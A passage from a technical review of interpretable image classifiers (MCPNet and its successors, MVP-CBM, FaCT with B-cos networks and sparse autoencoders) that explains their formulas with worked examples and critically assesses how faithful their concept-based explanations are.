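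Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its decision layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two. Whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on training. Schlinge and colleagues measured low consistency, which suggests that the prototypes often aren't meaningful.

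The guarantee also doesn't cover the encoder. In the ProtoPNet that Schlinge and colleagues trained, a picture passes through the convolutions of a ResNet50 and two further convolutional layers before the network compares the result with its prototypes. The last step of an ordinary ResNet50 can be explained just as exactly, and its encoder is just as opaque. The practical difference is that ProtoPNet ties each of its units to a training picture, while an analyst has to find out what the channels or concepts of a ResNet50 stand for.

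BagNet's guarantee extends to lower layers, because no pixel outside a 33-by-33-pixel patch can affect that patch's score. That may be why it did so well on the synthetic birds. But a convolutional network still computes each patch's features, and the explanation does not show whether a beak affected the score because of its colour or its curve.

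## Classifiers trained to decide from several layers: MCPNet and its successors

One way to show whether colour or shape mattered to a classifier's decision is to have the classifier use such properties directly. MCPNet attempts this by replacing the final linear layer with a comparison that uses feature maps from four depths of the network, so the early layers also affect the score directly.

### From four feature maps to 120 prototypes

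Wang and colleagues start with a network pretrained on ImageNet and remove its linear layer. With ResNet50, they take the map at the end of each of the four blocks and divide its channels into segments of 32. Block 1 has 256 channels and therefore 8 segments. The later blocks have 16, 32 and 64 segments, for a total of 120. Each segment should come to represent one concept.

Two segments could easily learn the same thing, so training includes a penalty based on centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of pictures, CKA records how similar each pair of pictures looks within one segment, does the same for a second segment, and compares the two records:

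CKA(X, Y) = H(X, Y) / √(H(X, X) × H(Y, Y)),

where H measures how closely two records agree. If both segments group the pictures by colour, the result is near 1. If one groups them by colour and the other by an unrelated property, it is near 0. The penalty is the average CKA over pairs of segments in the same block, added up over the four blocks. When Wang and colleagues trained on birds without it, two prototypes in block 2 both seemed to respond to edges, and two in block 3 both focused on white heads.

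The penalty makes segments differ from each other, but it does not guarantee that a person can understand any of them. On a collection of animal photographs, several prototypes in blocks 3 and 4 were empty. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network needed fewer concepts than it had segments.

MCPNet then condenses each segment into a single prototype. At every position of every training picture, a segment holds a list of 32 numbers. MCPNet uses weighted principal component analysis to find the direction along which these lists vary most, giving more weight to lists with larger magnitudes, which come from positions where the segment is more active. This direction is the prototype. All classes share the same prototypes, so MCPNet uses 120 for 200 bird species, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000.

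For a new picture, MCPNet computes the cosine similarity between a prototype and the segment's list at each position, keeps the highest value, and rescales it from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The result is the prototype's response, or strength. Because cosine similarity compares only directions, a weak pattern can score as high as a strong one.

People work out what a prototype stands for by looking at the five pictures with the highest responses. These can still be ambiguous, since five pictures of brown bears could point to brown, fur or bears. Prototypes from lower layers have the advantage that their small receptive fields narrow the possibilities. A prototype from block 1, for example, can't stand for a whole bear.

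### Choosing the nearest class

The 120 responses form a profile of the picture, which Wang and colleagues call its multi-level concept prototype distribution. MCPNet averages the profiles of all training pictures in a class, then assigns a new picture to the class with the nearest average. It measures the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is defined for lists that each sum to one:

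JS(P, Q) = ½ × sum of P(i) ln(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ × sum of Q(i) ln(Q(i)/M(i)),

where M is the midpoint between P and Q. Identical lists have a divergence of zero.

Take a toy version with two low-level and two high-level prototypes, and a picture whose profile happens to equal the average for class A:

| Prototype | Picture | Class A | Class B | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
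| Low-level 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Low-level 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.048 |
| High-level 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| High-level 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.096 |

The high-level entries are the same for both classes, so a classifier that used only those could not choose between them. With the low-level entries included, the divergence is zero from class A and about 0.096 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from class B, so MCPNet classifies the image as A.

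A second loss trains the profiles to suit this rule. It adds the picture's divergence from its own class average to a penalty for every other class whose average is closer to the picture than a margin, which is 0.01 for ResNet50. The toy picture would incur no loss because it matches class A perfectly and is well beyond the margin from class B. Wang and colleagues multiply this loss by 100 because it is much smaller than the CKA penalty. They recalculate the prototypes and class averages after each pass through the training pictures.

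The divergence is a sum of nonnegative terms, one per prototype, so MCPNet's last step can be explained exactly, much like a linear head. An analyst could add up the terms for each block to find how much of the distance between two classes came from block 1.

Wang and colleagues instead measure a prototype's importance for a single picture by its strength. In the toy case this gives the wrong order. Low-level prototype 2 is the weakest in the picture, at 0.10, but its weakness accounts for half the distance from class B. Both high-level prototypes are stronger, at 0.25, but contribute nothing. For whole classes, the paper measures importance by how much a prototype's average strength varies between classes. This gives the right answer here, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for each low-level prototype and zero for the others. The per-picture importance is thus not fully faithful even to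 MCPNet's own rule, although fixing this would take one line of code.

### Accuracy against an ordinary classifier

The main experiments use three collections of photographs: AWA2, with 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, Caltech101, with 9,146 pictures in 101 categories, and CUB, with 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. The ordinary classifier in the comparison is the same pretrained network with the usual linear layer, trained with the standard classification loss. Wang and colleagues also retrained four relatives of ProtoPNet from their published code, on whole pictures and with ImageNet pretraining. The results with ResNet50 were:

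| Classifier | AWA2 | Caltech101 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.92% | 94.21% | 77.94% |
| MCPNet | 93.92% | 93.88% | 80.15% |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 93.76% | 95.95% | 76.34% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 85.51% | 93.88% | 73.42% |
| PIP-Net | 85.99% | 87.86% | 70.99% |
| ProtoTree | 90.60% | 72.19% | 18.00% |

MCPNet is one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary classifier on AWA2 and a third of a point less accurate on Caltech101, a difference of about eight test pictures. On CUB it is 2.2 points more accurate. Across five networks and three collections, it was less accurate in 13 of 15 comparisons, by between 0.3 and 1.6 points, and about two points more accurate in the other two, both on CUB. The tables don't show how much results vary over repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be chance, but the overall pattern is consistent and the loss in accuracy is small.

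MCPNet's lead over other prototype networks is less secure. ProtoTree's 18% on CUB is mostly due to its pretraining. With a ResNet50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, ProtoTree reached 77.22%. Under the same conditions, MCPNet came second with 86.28%, behind ST-ProtoPNet with 87.63%.

A larger test used a tenth of the ImageNet training pictures and all 1,000 classes. MCPNet scored 61.73% and ST-ProtoPNet 58.15%. PIP-Net scored 0.10%, the same as guessing. It failed to train, so its score doesn't measure how well its kind of explanation suits large problems.

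### Five pictures of a new animal

Wang and colleagues expected lower layers to help most with classes the network had never seen. This is plausible, because a prototype for "brown" may help the network recognise a new animal, while one for "bobcat" is of little use. To test this, they divided the AWA2 animals into two groups and trained MCPNet on one. For each animal in the other group, they averaged the profiles of five randomly chosen pictures, then used these averages to classify the remaining pictures without further training.

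MCPNet got 73.79% of these pictures right, and the ordinary network got 60.55%. An ordinary network has no output for an unseen class, so Wang and colleagues gave it MCPNet's matching procedure. Both networks therefore decided by comparing prototype profiles, but they differed in how they were trained. The 13-point gap suggests that training features for this kind of matching makes the matching work better, but it doesn't show how much the lower layers contribute.

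Averaging the last-layer features of the five pictures, or fitting a new linear layer to those features, would have been a more natural baseline. Either might have beaten 60.55%, since ordinary training does not prepare a network for comparisons between segments of 32 channels.

The other prototype networks scored between 19.71% and 33.68%. Wang and colleagues trained them for a single pass over the new pictures, five per class, because MCPNet also processes each picture once. These networks learn by many small corrections, so one pass is very little training, and the scores probably understate what the networks could do.

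### The bobcat and the grizzly

The case for using lower layers in explanations rests mainly on examples. In the best-known example, PIP-Net mistakes a bobcat for a fox and MCPNet classifies it correctly. Wang and colleagues illustrate MCPNet's decision with one prototype from each block, which they interpret as brown colour, white colour, a dappled pattern and "bobcat". The strengths of these four prototypes in the picture are closer to the bobcat average than to the fox average.

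A user learns more from this explanation than from a box around an ear, because it shows that the coat's colour and markings were part of the comparison. But the prototype from block 4 already stands for "bobcat", and a strong response to it might have been enough to decide the class without any colours. One would have to check the terms of the divergence to see which block separated bobcat from fox.

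In the second example, which repeats the toy case with real animals, a picture of a grizzly bear produces high responses to high-level concepts of both grizzly bears and buffalo. According to Wang and colleagues, these responses alone would lead to confusion, which the low-level responses resolve. In another example, MCPNet classifies a picture correctly even though none of the high-level prototypes, including one that may represent sheep, directly matches it.

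The claim about what MCPNet "would" do in the grizzly example is untested, because the paper does not report what the network predicts when the lower-level entries are missing. The comparison with PIP-Net does not test it either, because the two networks differ in their training, prototypes and decision rule as well as in the layers they use. Pictures that MCPNet classifies correctly and PIP-Net does not are also easy to find. On AWA2 with ResNet50, the difference in accuracy alone implies at least 740 of them in the test set.

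The last feature map may still contain enough information to tell a grizzly from a buffalo when MCPNet's high-level responses tie. MCPNet reduces that map to 64 numbers, each the best match with a single direction. An ordinary linear layer receives 2,048 averages from the same map, and these may well include traces of colour and texture that are lost in the 64 responses. The ordinary ResNet50 was slightly more accurate than MCPNet on AWA2 using the last map alone.

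### From MCPNet to other networks

Wang and colleagues (2024) measure accuracy and illustrate the prototypes. They report no faithfulness score or user study, so they do not directly test whether their explanations are more faithful or more useful than those they criticise.

The paper also includes no version of MCPNet without the lower layers. One ablation, an experiment that removes a component to measure its contribution, removes each of the two losses in turn. On Caltech101, accuracy was 93.88% with both losses, 94.21% without the CKA penalty, and 44.85% with the CKA penalty alone. The other ablation changes the width of the segments. Reducing them from 32 channels to 8 creates 480 prototypes instead of 120, which raised accuracy on CUB from 80.15% to 81.22% and slightly lowered it on AWA2 and Caltech101. Because this adds prototypes at every depth at once, it cannot separate the contribution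 of block 1 from that of block 4.

The missing experiment is to train the same classifier on only the 64 responses from block 4. A sharp drop from 93.9% accuracy on AWA2 would show that the lower-level prototypes matter to MCPNet's decisions, while little change would mean that they add little, however informative they look.

Even a sharp fall would be evidence only about MCPNet. Its lower layers affect the decision directly because Wang and colleagues connected them to it and trained the whole encoder for 100 passes to use that connection. An ordinary ResNet50 has neither the connection nor the adjusted weights. The paper's comparison table lists MCPNet as needing no modification of the model. This is true in that MCPNet adds no modules or parameters, but converting a finished classifier to MCPNet produces a different classifier.

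MCPNet shows that a classifier can provide explanations from several layers with only a small loss of accuracy. This may be more useful to someone choosing a model for a new task than any fact about ordinary networks. However, it supports building classifiers differently and doesn't show whether last-layer explanations of existing classifiers are unfaithful.

MCPNet's explanations also cover less than the four rows of prototypes suggest. Brown fur can influence the decision through the entry for brown in block 1, and also by helping to produce the "bobcat" response in block 4. The explanation shows both responses but not how the first contributed to the second. MCPNet uses three earlier blocks of the encoder, as well as the last, as direct inputs to the decision, but it doesn't describe what happens between them.

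Good accuracy also doesn't confirm that the prototypes represent what their pictures appear to show. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites work by Sinha and colleagues in which concepts learned without labels often came out completely different, although the networks performed comparably to ones without explanations. MCPNet also learns its concepts without labels, so it would be worth training it several times to check whether the same colours and textures reappear.

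*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes another design with prototypes at several depths, a network for handwritten digits whose prototype layers form a chain. The network measures how far a picture is from each prototype in one layer, encodes those distances, and compares the result with the next layer's prototypes. Only the last layer's distances determine the class. A decoder turns every prototype back into a picture that people can inspect. In a two-class experiment, the network predicted accurately and produced pictures that looked like a 0, but its internal mechanism was more closely aligned with a 1. This chain covers more of the computation than MCPNet does, because everything passes through the prototypes, but its pictures could still mislead.

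### MCPNet++

Wang and colleagues published a successor, MCPNet++, in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They repeat their earlier claim about faithfulness and extend the method to vision transformers. In their experiments, MCPNet++ achieves competitive accuracy with both ResNet50 and a transformer, DeiT-B-16.

A transformer keeps the same number of channels throughout, so its earlier layers can supply a larger share of the concepts. The example settings that Wang and colleagues provide with their code give each of four layers 24 concepts, so half of the 96 entries come from the two earlier layers. In MCPNet's ResNet50, the first two blocks supply 24 of 120. Wang and colleagues also replace the earlier fixed-margin loss with a contrastive one, which makes the profiles of pictures from the same class more similar and separates those from different classes.

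MCPNet++ adds layer-wise dropout, which randomly leaves out the features of one layer at a time during training. Wang and colleagues introduce this to stop the classifier from relying only on the most discriminative layer, which is probably the last. If so, a classifier with access to several layers does not automatically use them evenly, and the lower-level part of its explanations may describe a minor influence. Dropout corrects this by changing the classifier, which makes a multi-level explanation more appropriate to MCPNet++ but also makes MCPNet++ less like an ordinary network.

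Dropout would also make ablation more reliable for MCPNet++ than for the original MCPNet. MCPNet++ is trained to classify with one layer missing, so removing a layer would not give it unfamiliar inputs. The drop in accuracy when each block is removed would therefore be a fair estimate of how much the classifier depends on that block.

MCPNet++ also uses a large language model to caption the concepts. The model receives the pictures with the highest responses, together with the patches that caused them, and proposes several short descriptions. Users then don't have to guess what each concept means, but if all the patches show red balls, the model has no more basis than a person for choosing between "red" and "round". Multiple descriptions at least let users consider the alternatives.

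Edited pictures can help choose between them. On the project page, Wang and colleagues show an animal that MCPNet++ misclassifies as a fox. When an edit turns its fur grey, the prediction changes to wolf, and a chart shows which concept responses changed with it. Unlike the grizzly example, this is an intervention, so it gives direct evidence that fur colour affected the decision for this picture.

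The switch from fox to wolf is weaker evidence for the lower layers, because grey fur changes the features at every depth, including the last, and an ordinary classifier might make the same switch. A stricter test would combine the low-level responses from the grey animal with the high-level responses from the original and check whether the prediction still changes. According to the page, the discovered concepts also align closely with human understanding, but the support shown is captions and selected pictures, which let a reader judge a few concepts but not the average one.

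The same page classifies one post-hoc method, VCC, as multi-level, so explaining several depths does not require a classifier built for the purpose.

### Linking the prototypes of neighbouring layers

Moon and Shin (2025) argue in *MCPNet-CLL* that MCPNet leaves the relations between layers largely unconstrained, which can produce fragmented or redundant hierarchies. Their cross-layer linking loss draws each prototype closer to the most related prototype in the next layer and pushes it away from prototypes that are similar but unrelated in meaning. A further term stops prototypes within a layer from converging on the same concept.

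Moon and Shin's version matched or exceeded the baseline's accuracy on synthetic shapes and on the three datasets used for MCPNet. They also report higher scores for the completeness, purity and distinctiveness of the concepts, which the original paper did not measure.

They conclude that the model's reasoning is represented more faithfully because the visualisations show concepts developing smoothly from layer to layer. The visualisations don't justify that conclusion. The loss rewards similarity between prototypes in neighbouring layers, so training should produce a smooth sequence whether or not the lower concept helps to cause the higher one. To test whether "brown patch" helps to cause "brown fur" in the next layer, one would suppress the first and see whether the second weakens.

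### Medical concepts matched to several layers

*MVP-CBM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends concept bottleneck models to several layers, using medical images and concepts named in advance. A language model or human experts list diagnostic attributes such as colour, border and shape, with several concepts under each, for example "uniformly tan" under colour. Existing concept bottleneck models compare these concepts with the output of the encoder's last layer, but *MVP-CBM* reports that some concepts match earlier layers better. In a model for skin diseases, one pattern of blood vessels activated layer 7 more strongly than layers 9 and 11.

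MVP-CBM therefore compares every concept with every layer of a vision transformer. It calculates how well each concept matches a layer's summary of the whole image and converts the results into shares that sum to one within that layer. It then multiplies each share by the similarity between the concept's text and the layer's local features. For each concept, it discards the layers that contribute least, adds up the contributions of the rest, and passes the totals to a linear layer that predicts the disease.

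On seven medical datasets, MVP-CBM's balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 1.0 to 7.8 percentage points higher than that of Explicd, the best earlier concept model in the comparison. MVP-CBM also beat ordinary classifiers in most cases, but on one set of retinal photographs it scored 65.50%, while an ordinary vision transformer scored 66.61%.

Comparing MVP-CBM with Explicd, which uses only the last layer, does not supply the test missing for MCPNet, because the two models also pool and weight features differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not test MVP-CBM with the last layer alone. Their ablations suggest that access to several layers is not enough to outperform Explicd. On skin lesions, the full model scored 87.83% and Explicd 86.85%. All nine modified versions of MVP-CBM still drew on several layers but scored below Explicd, between 63.37% and 85.02%. The gain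 apparently depends on a carefully tuned way of combining the layers.

The finding about preferred layers is more relevant to the general dispute, because it concerns where information about a named concept is easiest to find. In one example, the attribute "dermoscopic patterns" had its highest share around layer 8 of 12, while the shares for border and shape rose towards layer 12. But the shares sum to one within each layer, so an attribute's share can rise because the others match that layer badly. And a concept that is easier to read at layer 8 may still reach the last layer in a form the classifier can use.

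MVP-CBM shows a doctor the five concepts with the highest totals. For one mammogram, it correctly predicts a benign mass and lists high density and well-defined borders, while Explicd predicts a malignant mass and emphasises irregular calcifications. Because the totals combine all the layers, the list does not show which layers the evidence came from. The list also ranks concepts by activation without multiplying by their weights in the final linear layer so, as with MCPNet's strengths, a concept can rank high and hardly affect the diagnosis.

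## FaCT: a classifier whose concepts at every depth add up to the score

*FaCT*, short for Faithful Concept Traces (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), introduced a classifier that keeps its layers separate and calculates how they are linked. MCPNet, by contrast, shows responses from four blocks without connecting them, and MVP-CBM merges its layers into one total per concept. In FaCT, an analyst can pick a layer, and the contributions of that layer's concepts add up exactly to the logit.

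FaCT combines two existing ideas. B-cos layers make the whole network equivalent to a single matrix for any given picture, and sparse autoencoders turn a layer's channels into concepts.

### A network that becomes one matrix

An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and usually sets negative results to zero. *B-cos Networks* (2022) replaced this with a unit that has no bias:

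output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

where x is the input, ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, cos is the cosine of the angle between them, and B is a constant chosen before training. If B is 1, the unit is linear. If B is 2, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces only half the linear output. A unit can therefore produce a large output only when its weights line up with its input, and in image classifiers this alignment increased with B.

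With B = 2, weights (0.8, 0.6) and input (3, 4), the dot product is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 0.96 × 4.8 = 4.608. Multiplying the weights by 0.96 first gives (0.768, 0.576), and applying these to the input gives the same output, 2.304 + 2.304 = 4.608. For this input, the unit behaves exactly like a linear unit with the adjusted weights, so its output is the sum of one contribution from each input number.

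A layer contains many such units, so its adjusted weights form a matrix M(x), and its output is M(x) times x. The next layer multiplies that output by a matrix of its own. The product of all these matrices is again a matrix, so for one picture the entire network reduces to

logits = M(picture) × picture.

Multiplying each entry in the matrix's "school bus" row by the corresponding pixel value gives pixel contributions that add up to the school bus logit. The matrix is different for each image.

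*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) extends the design to networks that process graphs and calls this property dynamic linearity. It points out that ordinary networks allow a similar rewriting, because setting negative values to zero amounts to multiplying each number by one or zero. But nothing makes the weights of an ordinary network align with its inputs, so its matrix generally doesn't show what the network responds to. Biases would also make the sum incorrect because, as *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) explains, the matrix is a complete summary only if no bias adds to the output separately.

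### From channels to concepts

A B-cos network by itself provides only a heatmap. FaCT adds concepts with sparse autoencoders. At each position of a feature map, the encoder multiplies the channel values by a learned matrix, sets negative results to zero, and keeps only the largest few. In most of the published networks, it keeps 16 or 32 numbers out of 8,192 or 16,384. Each remaining number is the strength of one concept. A decoder then multiplies each concept's direction by its strength and adds up the results to approximate the original channel values.

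Parchami-Araghi and colleagues started from trained B-cos networks and trained only the autoencoders, which they built without the usual biases. The later layers of FaCT receive the features rebuilt by the autoencoders instead of the original ones. CRAFT also rebuilds features from concepts, but the network it explains never uses the rebuilt features.

Let u(k) be the strength of concept k at one position, v(k) its direction, and m(c) the weights that the remaining layers apply to that position for class c in this picture. The rebuilt features are the sum of u(k)v(k), so

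logit(c) = sum over positions and concepts of u(k) × (m(c) · v(k)).

A concept's contribution is the sum of its terms over all positions. No constant is left over, so the contributions of all concepts sum to the logit. The derivation is the same however many layers follow the autoencoder.

The same reasoning applies from concepts down to pixels. Keeping a concept's strength or setting it to zero multiplies it by one or zero, so each strength is also a matrix row times the pixels. The pixel contributions to a concept therefore add up to its activation, which is its total strength over all positions. FaCT draws its heatmaps from these contributions, whereas ProtoPNet makes its heatmaps by enlarging a coarse grid.

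### Two accounts of the same logit

Suppose a picture of a school bus activates two early concepts, "yellow" with strength 2 and "curve" with strength 4. For this picture, the layers between the early and late concepts reduce to fixed multipliers. They give the late concept "bus body" a strength of 1.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 4, and the late concept "wheel" a strength of 0 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. The last layers then compute a logit of 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10.

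| Early concept | Through "bus body" | Through "wheel" | Total for the early concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Curve | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total for the late concept | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The early account is 6 + 4 and the late account is 8 + 2. Both divide up the same logit of 10, so adding them together would give 20, twice the real value.

The two lists describe one logit only if a single network contains both autoencoders. A FaCT with an autoencoder at block 2 is a different classifier from a FaCT with an autoencoder at block 4, and the two will usually give slightly different logits.

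In Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' school bus example, an early-layer "yellow" concept contributes 4.3% of the logit. An early-layer "curve" concept contributes 2.9% of the activation of a late-layer "wheel" concept, which contributes to the logit.

Yellow may well contribute more to the school bus score than one concept's 4.3% share suggests, since other early concepts could also respond to yellow edges or particular shades. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that an assumption built into sparse autoencoders breaks visual concepts into pieces.

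### Accuracy and the length of the list

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built FaCT from a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer, with autoencoders at several depths. ImageNet accuracy was never more than 3% below that of the same B-cos network without an autoencoder. This comparison doesn't include any accuracy lost by switching from an ordinary network to a B-cos network. On the CUB birds, a ResNet-34 lost less than 1%. Adding an autoencoder increased the DenseNet's computing time for 50,000 pictures only slightly, from 104 seconds to between 108 and 112.

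Reading the explanation may take more effort than computing it. At the end of block 2, a ResNet-50 has 784 positions with up to 32 active concepts each, so one picture could in principle activate all 8,192 concepts. At the end of block 4, it has 49 positions with up to 16 active concepts each, so the most it can activate is 784. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that far fewer concepts than these maximums cover 80% of the positive contributions to a logit. They also found that early layers need more active concepts than late ones to reach the same accuracy.

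The paper's examples mostly follow the usual progression from simple to complex features. Early concepts in the DenseNet include red dots, curves and tiles, and late ones include baby faces and ping-pong balls. But the late layer also has a concept for red surfaces, and the transformer has one for bright yellow in the ninth of its ten blocks. If these names are right, colour can remain a separate concept close to the end of the network, and an explanation from there can include it. An early layer would then be needed more to show how the network detected the colour than to name it.

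### Measuring whether a concept is consistent

A concept that responds to wheels in one image and grass in the next is of little use, even if its contribution to the score is exact. Earlier tests of consistency compared concepts with body or object parts that people had outlined by hand. These tests fail for concepts that nobody outlined, such as a bicycle helmet in a dataset labelled with parts of animals and vehicles.

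Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose the C² score, which uses DINOv2, a separate vision model whose features tend to be similar for matching parts of different pictures. For each picture, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels, giving more weight to pixels that are bright in the concept's heatmap. The result, e(k, I), describes what concept k responded to in picture I. They then compare the pictures in pairs:

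consistency(k) = sum over pairs I ≠ J of s(k, I) × s(k, J) × cos(e(k, I), e(k, J)),

where s(k, I) is the share of the concept's total activation that falls in picture I. The score is the average consistency of all concepts minus the consistency of a random concept with random heatmaps.

Subtracting the random result makes comparisons between methods fairer. Random concepts score almost zero (0.0005) on pictures from all classes, but 0.40 on average when all the pictures come from one class, because those pictures resemble each other. Without the correction, a method like CRAFT, which finds separate concepts for each class, would have an unfair advantage.

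| Network and layer | Single channels | FaCT concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, block 3 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-50, block 4 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34 on birds, block 3 of 4 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34 on birds, block 4 of 4 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

These are large improvements over single channels of the same B-cos networks, but single channels are a weak baseline because they often respond to several unrelated things. FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than CRAFT's on a ResNet-50. Some of that difference may come from the heatmaps. CRAFT produces blurred heatmaps by enlarging a coarse grid, and the blur mixes in features from the surroundings even if the concept itself is clean.

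The formula also gives higher scores to concepts that occur in many pictures. Because it excludes comparisons of a picture with itself, a perfectly consistent concept scores 0.9 before the correction if it is equally active in ten pictures, and 0.99 if it is equally active in a hundred.

The C² score agrees fairly well with human judgement. In FaCT's user study, its ranking of concepts correlated positively with the ratings of all 38 participants, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. But the study covered only concepts from late layers. DINOv2 probably represents the curve of a wheel and the curve of a teapot quite differently, which would give a good "curve" concept a low score. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open how well DINOv2 suits different kinds of concepts, so I would put less weight on the C² scores of early layers.

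### Deleting concepts, and a few that are always on

To test whether the contributions identify the concepts that matter, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of assigned importance, using eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They compared FaCT's contributions with two established measures, saliency and Sobol indices, on the same concepts. Saliency uses the gradient of the logit, and Sobol indices estimate a concept's influence by switching off random sets of concepts.

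Deleting concepts in order of their FaCT contributions made the logit and the accuracy fall fastest in both the DenseNet and the ResNet-50. The advantage was largest at early layers. The comparison with Sobol indices is a little unfair, because CRAFT normally calculates them from 32 sampling designs, and the large number of concepts made it practical to use only four. Even four required more than 32,000 passes through the network for each picture.

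At block 2 of 4, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts are active in every picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent the average features, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. An ordinary autoencoder could store that average in its biases, but FaCT omits biases so that its concepts add up exactly to the score, which probably helped create these always-active concepts.

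The collapse shows that FaCT ranks these concepts highly and that the network depends on them, but not that they help to explain any particular decision. A user who asks why a picture was classified as a school bus may find, near the top of the early list, concepts that are just as active for a teapot. Deleting these concepts also leaves later layers with features that lack their average, which they never normally receive, so the usual objection to deletion tests applies. Better evidence for the ranking comes from a second test, in which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues didn't delete the always-active concepts. The sudden collapse disappeared, but FaCT's contributions still did better than the other measures.

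### A basketball picture classified as volleyball

FaCT uses the same concepts for all classes, which makes it easier to examine a mistake. In one example, a DenseNet classifies a basketball picture as volleyball. The ordinary B-cos heatmaps for the two classes do not show why. The concept lists show that a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and bare limbs contribute to both logits. One other concept contributes only to volleyball and another only to basketball.

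In CRAFT's explanation of the same confusion, what looks like the same "floor" concept appears twice, once for each class, with nothing to connect the two, so FaCT's shared list is clearly more convenient here.

The shared concepts explain why the two classes have similar scores, but not necessarily why volleyball scored higher. If the ball adds 2.0 to the volleyball logit and 1.9 to the basketball logit, it accounts for only 0.1 of the difference. To find the concepts that matter most, an analyst would have to subtract each concept's basketball contribution from its volleyball contribution and look for the largest differences. The published example gives each contribution as a percentage of the positive total for its own class, and because those totals differ, subtracting the percentages doesn't give the difference in logits.

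This example also uses block 4 of 4, the last feature map. An ordinary network with a linear head and a shared set of concepts could give much the same comparison, apart from the exact heatmaps. The example is therefore a good argument for sharing concepts between classes, but it does not show that lower layers help explain a mistake.

### How much an exact sum guarantees

FaCT's contributions describe FaCT, not the network it was built from. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, make this distinction for concept methods in general. They prove a limit on the gap between a network's normal output and its output from rebuilt features:

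output gap ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L measures how strongly the remaining layers can amplify a change in the features. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the actual gap was about a tenth of this limit at the last feature map and about a quarter of it after averaging.

FaCT avoids the gap by classifying with the rebuilt network. As with MCPNet, its explanations therefore describe a new classifier rather than a ResNet50 already in use.

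Another limit is that the matrix depends on the picture, so a contribution of 4.3% does not mean that the logit would fall by 4.3% without the yellow. For example, take the small unit with weights (0.8, 0.6) and input (3, 4). If the first input number becomes zero, the cosine falls from 0.96 to 0.6 and the output falls from 4.61 to 1.44. The output falls by 3.17, although the first number's contribution was only 2.30. The table compares four ways to divide the original output of 4.61.

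| Method | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, as in FaCT | 2.30 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Gradient times input | 2.95 | 1.66 | 4.61 |
| Loss when the number is removed | 3.17 | 2.69 | 5.86 |
| Output from the number alone | 1.92 | 1.44 | 3.36 |

The first two rows both add up exactly to the output, but one splits it equally and the other gives almost two thirds of it to the first number. FaCT's method treats the adjusted weights as fixed, while the gradient accounts for how they change with the input. An exact sum therefore doesn't single out one correct explanation.

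Kůr and colleagues prove that the last three methods in the table always agree when the head and decoder are both linear. At earlier layers they can differ, as they do here. So having contributions that add up to the logit is a weaker guarantee at block 2 than at a linear last layer, where removing a concept also lowers the logit by exactly that concept's contribution. The deletion tests support FaCT's choice in practice, but the comparison was with saliency and Sobol indices, not gradient times input.

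The list of concepts also depends on the autoencoder. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained several for the same DenseNet layers, varying the number of active concepts, and measured how similar the resulting sets were. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the similarity was 0.76 at block 2 and 0.70 at block 4. Two developers could therefore start from the same B-cos network and get partly different concepts, and each list would still add up exactly to its own classifier's logit.

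Some of FaCT's concepts may mean nothing to people. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which studies language models, accurately measuring the contributions of the wrong units still doesn't make an explanation understandable. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that some of FaCT's concepts received low ratings in their user study, and they don't know whether a network without such concepts could perform as well.

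Two members of the FaCT team, Rao and Schiele, have since worked on shortening the list. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large set of autoencoder concepts and an ordinary classifier as a teacher. It builds a new classifier by adding one concept at a time, choosing the one that best explains where its predictions still differ from the teacher's. Across six image collections, the new classifier used 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. Its C² score was 0.36, compared with 0.27 for concepts chosen at random. For an easy picture of a gorilla, two concepts were enough for 90% confidence.

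AnyBottle takes its concepts from the output of an ordinary encoder, without B-cos layers. Its linear last step can be explained exactly, but it can't trace its concepts exactly back to the pixels, as FaCT can, and it has no concepts from lower layers. Stammer and colleagues warn that the new classifier will reproduce any misleading shortcut the teacher relies on, but they expect a short list of concepts to make such shortcuts easier for people to find.

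## Observations of the intermediate layers of ordinary classifiers

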